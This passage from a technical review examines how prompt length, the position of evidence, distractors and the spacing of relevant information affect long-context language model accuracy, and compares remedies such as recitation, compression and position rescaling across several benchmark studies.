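| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
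| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

The second and third experiments isolate different problems, though Du and colleagues treat all of the results as the effect of length. In the second, the model has more tokens to attend to, but the distance from evidence to question stays the same, so slowing the decay of attention with distance would correct little. The spaces probably take some of the attention, as any extra tokens do under softmax. The third adds no tokens to attend to and changes only the position numbers, so the fault lies in how the model handles position signals, which rescaling tries to repair. Removing the filler would solve both problems.

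The three commercial models in the study, all from 2024 or early 2025, mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and nothing on adding variables, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude lost 68 points on MMLU, an outlier, so that test should be repeated. Claude's figures for adding variables and for programming are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copy. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), which added irrelevant text while keeping the evidence and the difficulty constant, reports trends consistent with those of Du and colleagues.

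Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation. This is prompt compression done by the main model itself. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. About 6 points of this gain may be unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-prompt benchmark, GPT-4o gained 4 points on one at 32,000 tokens and nothing on the other at 128,000 tokens.

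The recitation method works only if the model can find the evidence. Du and colleagues left out the open models' RULER results because failed recitations pushed the scores below the baseline. Position bias can therefore still hurt performance during the recitation step.

### Distractors and length

Longer prompts ordinarily contain more distractors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the length at about 20,000 tokens, balanced the evidence between the beginning, middle and end, and varied only how easily the model could confuse the distractors with the evidence. The results fit the idea that the number of confusable distractors matters separately from the number of tokens, although the experiment did not measure attention.

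Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, ran the opposite test on newer models by removing text. On BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of old books, one version of the test kept every fact and deleted only the filler. Another cut the middle out of the prompt regardless of what it contained. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on 240 questions:

| Model | Full prompt | Quarter left, facts kept | Quarter left, middle removed |
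|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

Cutting the middle deleted at least one fact from more than 99% of the prompts, so that test can't show the effect of length. When the facts were kept, shortening the prompt to a quarter of its length raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 10 points and made no real difference to the two stronger models. On GraphWalks, where the model has to follow links through a list of connections, none of the four models' scores changed significantly, even though the typical prompt had about 68,000 tokens. A perfect compressor would have saved these models computation but hardly improved their answers.

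The flat result for Opus may not be the ceiling effect Arjmandi proposes, since a score of 0.73 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The scores by task suggest another explanation. Opus correctly answered nearly all the questions that needed one fact, even with 32,000 tokens of filler. On questions that needed two, it scored 0.90 without filler, 0.40 with 32,000 tokens of filler, and 0.35 after compression deleted three quarters of that text. The harm from length seems to occur well before 32,000 tokens, and 4x compression was not enough to undo it. However, each of these scores comes from only 20 questions, and the questions may not have been equally hard at both lengths.

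### How the bias changes as the window fills

Position and length also interact. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that studies of short prompts tended to find the lost-in-the-middle effect, while some studies of very long prompts did not. They suspected that the effect depended mainly on the share of the context window that the prompt filled. A prompt of 6,000 tokens fills three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token one.

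They tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompts filled between 6% and 100% of the window, with the relevant passage at the start, in the middle or at the end. Each passage came with two yes-or-no questions. In one passage, John's kitchen has a marble floor and Ethan is in John's kitchen. The retrieval question is whether the kitchen has a marble floor, and the reasoning question is whether Ethan is in a room with a marble floor.

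Veseli and colleagues measured the bias as follows:

primacy = accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

When primacy and recency are both positive, their sum is the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect. Otherwise the strength is zero. The effect was strongest when the prompt filled about a quarter of the context window for reasoning and about 38% for retrieval. Recency grew until the prompt filled half the window and then levelled off. Primacy held steady until about the same point and then fell steeply. Eventually, models did no better with the passage at the start than in the middle, or even did worse. When the prompt filled the window, Llama-3-70B did best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the start.

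The lost-in-the-middle effect therefore disappears in a nearly full window, but position bias remains, because the model still favours text near the question. For three of the models, reasoning accuracy for text in the middle and at the end was higher when the window was full than when it was between half full and full, which means much of the loss from length fell on text at the start.

A remedy that works at one prompt length may therefore fail at another. Putting the best document first helps a model that strongly favors the start of the prompt, but would harm the same model once the context window is nearly full. Scaling factors or attention profiles measured on short prompts may also fail on longer ones.

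The halfway point is not a general rule, however. In the original test, 20 documents filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,096-token window and 18% of the longer-context version's window, yet the two versions' curves were almost identical and both showed strong primacy. Gupte and colleagues also argue that relative position matters more than absolute position, because Llama-3.1-8B's near-perfect results got worse as its window filled. But the longer prompts also contained more distractors, which could explain the decline.

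On the paired questions, Qwen-2.5-32B got 82% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 38% when it had not. When retrieval succeeded, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues. Position mostly affects whether the model finds the text, while length can also make it worse at using the text it has found.

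### When the relevant text is in several places

Most tests of position bias move a single document within the prompt. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in Findings of ACL 2025) introduced LongPiBench, in which each question has about ten relevant pieces of information.

The benchmark has three tasks: finding all the records in a table that match a condition, writing code with an unfamiliar library, and picking out Wikipedia passages that help answer a question. Tian and colleagues wrote 15 to 20 examples per task, used prompts of about 32,000 tokens, and rearranged each example in two ways. To test absolute position, they kept the ten pieces within one sixteenth of the prompt and moved this segment from the start of the prompt to the end. To test distance, they started with the pieces side by side and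 spread them out in 15 steps until they covered the whole prompt, with a random starting point.

The table gives the share of matching records that each model found. "First step apart" means gaps of roughly 240 tokens between records.

| Model | Ten records close together, worst to best position | Side by side | First step apart | Spread over the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.0–100% | 100% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
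| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 99.5–100% | 100% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 91.5–99.5% | 100% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0–99.0% | 100% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.5–100% | 100% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0–99.5% | 95.0% | 39.0% | 42.5% |

Most of the larger models had little trouble with absolute position, but all of them did worse when the records were farther apart. Weak positions in the prompt do not explain these losses. GPT-4o-mini found at least 96% of the records when they were grouped together, wherever the group was placed, but only 80% when they were spread out. If the chance of finding a record depended only on its own position, the score would have stayed at 96% or more. Removing absolute position bias entirely would therefore not recover those 16 points.

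Tian and colleagues got their result on absolute position with the question both before and after the text. When they put it only at the end, as most prompts do, GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 36% at its worst position. So the model's apparent robustness came largely from repeating the question, which adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt.

There is also reason to doubt that distance alone explains the other result. When the records were first moved apart, they covered about a fifteenth of the prompt, hardly more than the sixteenth they occupied in the test of absolute position. A published answer from the Wikipedia task lists documents 920, 927, 935 and so on to 986, which suggests that the absolute test also left gaps between the pieces. If the table task followed the same pattern, almost the same spacing gave GPT-4o-mini at least 96% in one test and 84.5% in the other, and the paper does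 not explain why. The effect was also much weaker on other tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 95% or more at every distance on the Wikipedia task, and the programming scores rose and fell without a clear pattern.

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with questions that need two documents out of 18. They divided the prompt into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each. Changing the distance between the two documents within one part usually changed accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. Moving both to another part changed it far more. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one document in each of those parts, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of the two scores. They call this the weakest link effect, because the document that the model is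 less likely to notice limits accuracy.

Both studies may be right about their own tasks. Two facts among 18 short documents are never far apart, and missing either one ruins the answer. To list ten records from a long table, the model has to keep searching after it finds the first few, which is easy when the records are close together.

Zhang, Meng and Collier also tried telling the models which two documents held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when both documents were at the end, and it narrowed the accuracy gaps between parts of the prompt. The models could often combine the facts once the prompt identified the right documents. The hint also reduces the search to two documents, so the gain is an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve.

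Compression can reduce a loss from distance by deleting the text between the relevant pieces. Reordering can also reduce it if the ranking program identifies all of those pieces. PINE makes the spacing between whole documents irrelevant, though this does not guarantee a good answer. Pos2Distill's version for two documents targets the problem directly.

Rescaling can do little about the distance between records. Ten records spread over 32,000 tokens are about 3,600 tokens apart, and a scaling factor of 2 makes this look like 1,800. Most of the larger models had already suffered more than half of their eventual loss at a distance of 240. Attention calibration does not bring documents closer together. None of the studies discussed so far reports a result for any of these remedies on LongPiBench.

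### Evidence on the strongest models

Tests of the most capable models in 2026 mostly report averages by length or difficulty, not accuracy by position. Arjmandi's scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are such averages. In October 2026, Li and colleagues measured the newest position curves, including GPT-5.2's, on short English prompts with easy distractors and found them nearly flat.

Cost is probably one reason for the gap. Veseli and colleagues report that their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo cost about $10,000 with only three positions, and every extra position adds another set of long prompts. Rahimi and colleagues point out another problem, that task difficulty and prompt length both affect the accuracies researchers use to infer position bias.

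The most demanding recent test of long prompts suggests a different limit. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, descriptions of scientific papers and their references, and asked them whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. All the papers dated from April 2026 or later, so the models could not have learned the links in training.

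Increasing the prompt from about 200,000 to 922,000 tokens or changing the type of distracting text made no clear difference, but lengthening the chain did. With chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models got every question wrong when asked to count the connected papers. Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching before they reach the answer. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help. In Zhang, Meng and Collier's smaller task, however, a model that reasoned at length did as well with 18 documents as with only the two relevant ones.

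For questions like these, equalising attention or removing irrelevant text would probably help little, because the model's difficulty is in following the relevant links.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A developer can tell whether length or position matters more by running the same few hundred questions with only the relevant text, then with that text at the best position in the full prompt, and then with it at several other positions. If most of the drop in accuracy already appears at the best position, shortening the prompt can address it but equalising attention cannot. If most of the drop appears only at the other positions, calibration or retraining may recover the accuracy without deleting any text. If the model already fails with only the relevant text, neither shortening the prompt nor changing attention will help.

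CALIOPE's Moses setting shows that this division is too simple for changes to position signals. The subtraction at the start of this section implied that making every position as good as the best would raise Llama-3.1-8B from 34% to 44.5% on 100 documents. Moses raised every position to at least 50% without removing any tokens, so it also recovered loss that had looked like an effect of length.

Length may have hurt performance partly through the position numbers, which Moses changes. Alternatively, Moses may help this model on prompts of any length. Testing Moses with 20 documents would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the benefit does not carry over to every model and task.

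Moses is also hard to reconcile with the masking experiment. Du and colleagues' masked tokens created the same kind of gap in the position numbers that Moses inserts. A gap of 7,500 lowered the same Llama model's accuracy on all four tasks, yet with Moses accuracy rose even when the gold document was on the far side of the gap from the question. The tasks differ, and Moses keeps half of the documents close to the question, but neither difference obviously explains why a gap would lower accuracy in the masking experiment and raise it so much with Moses.
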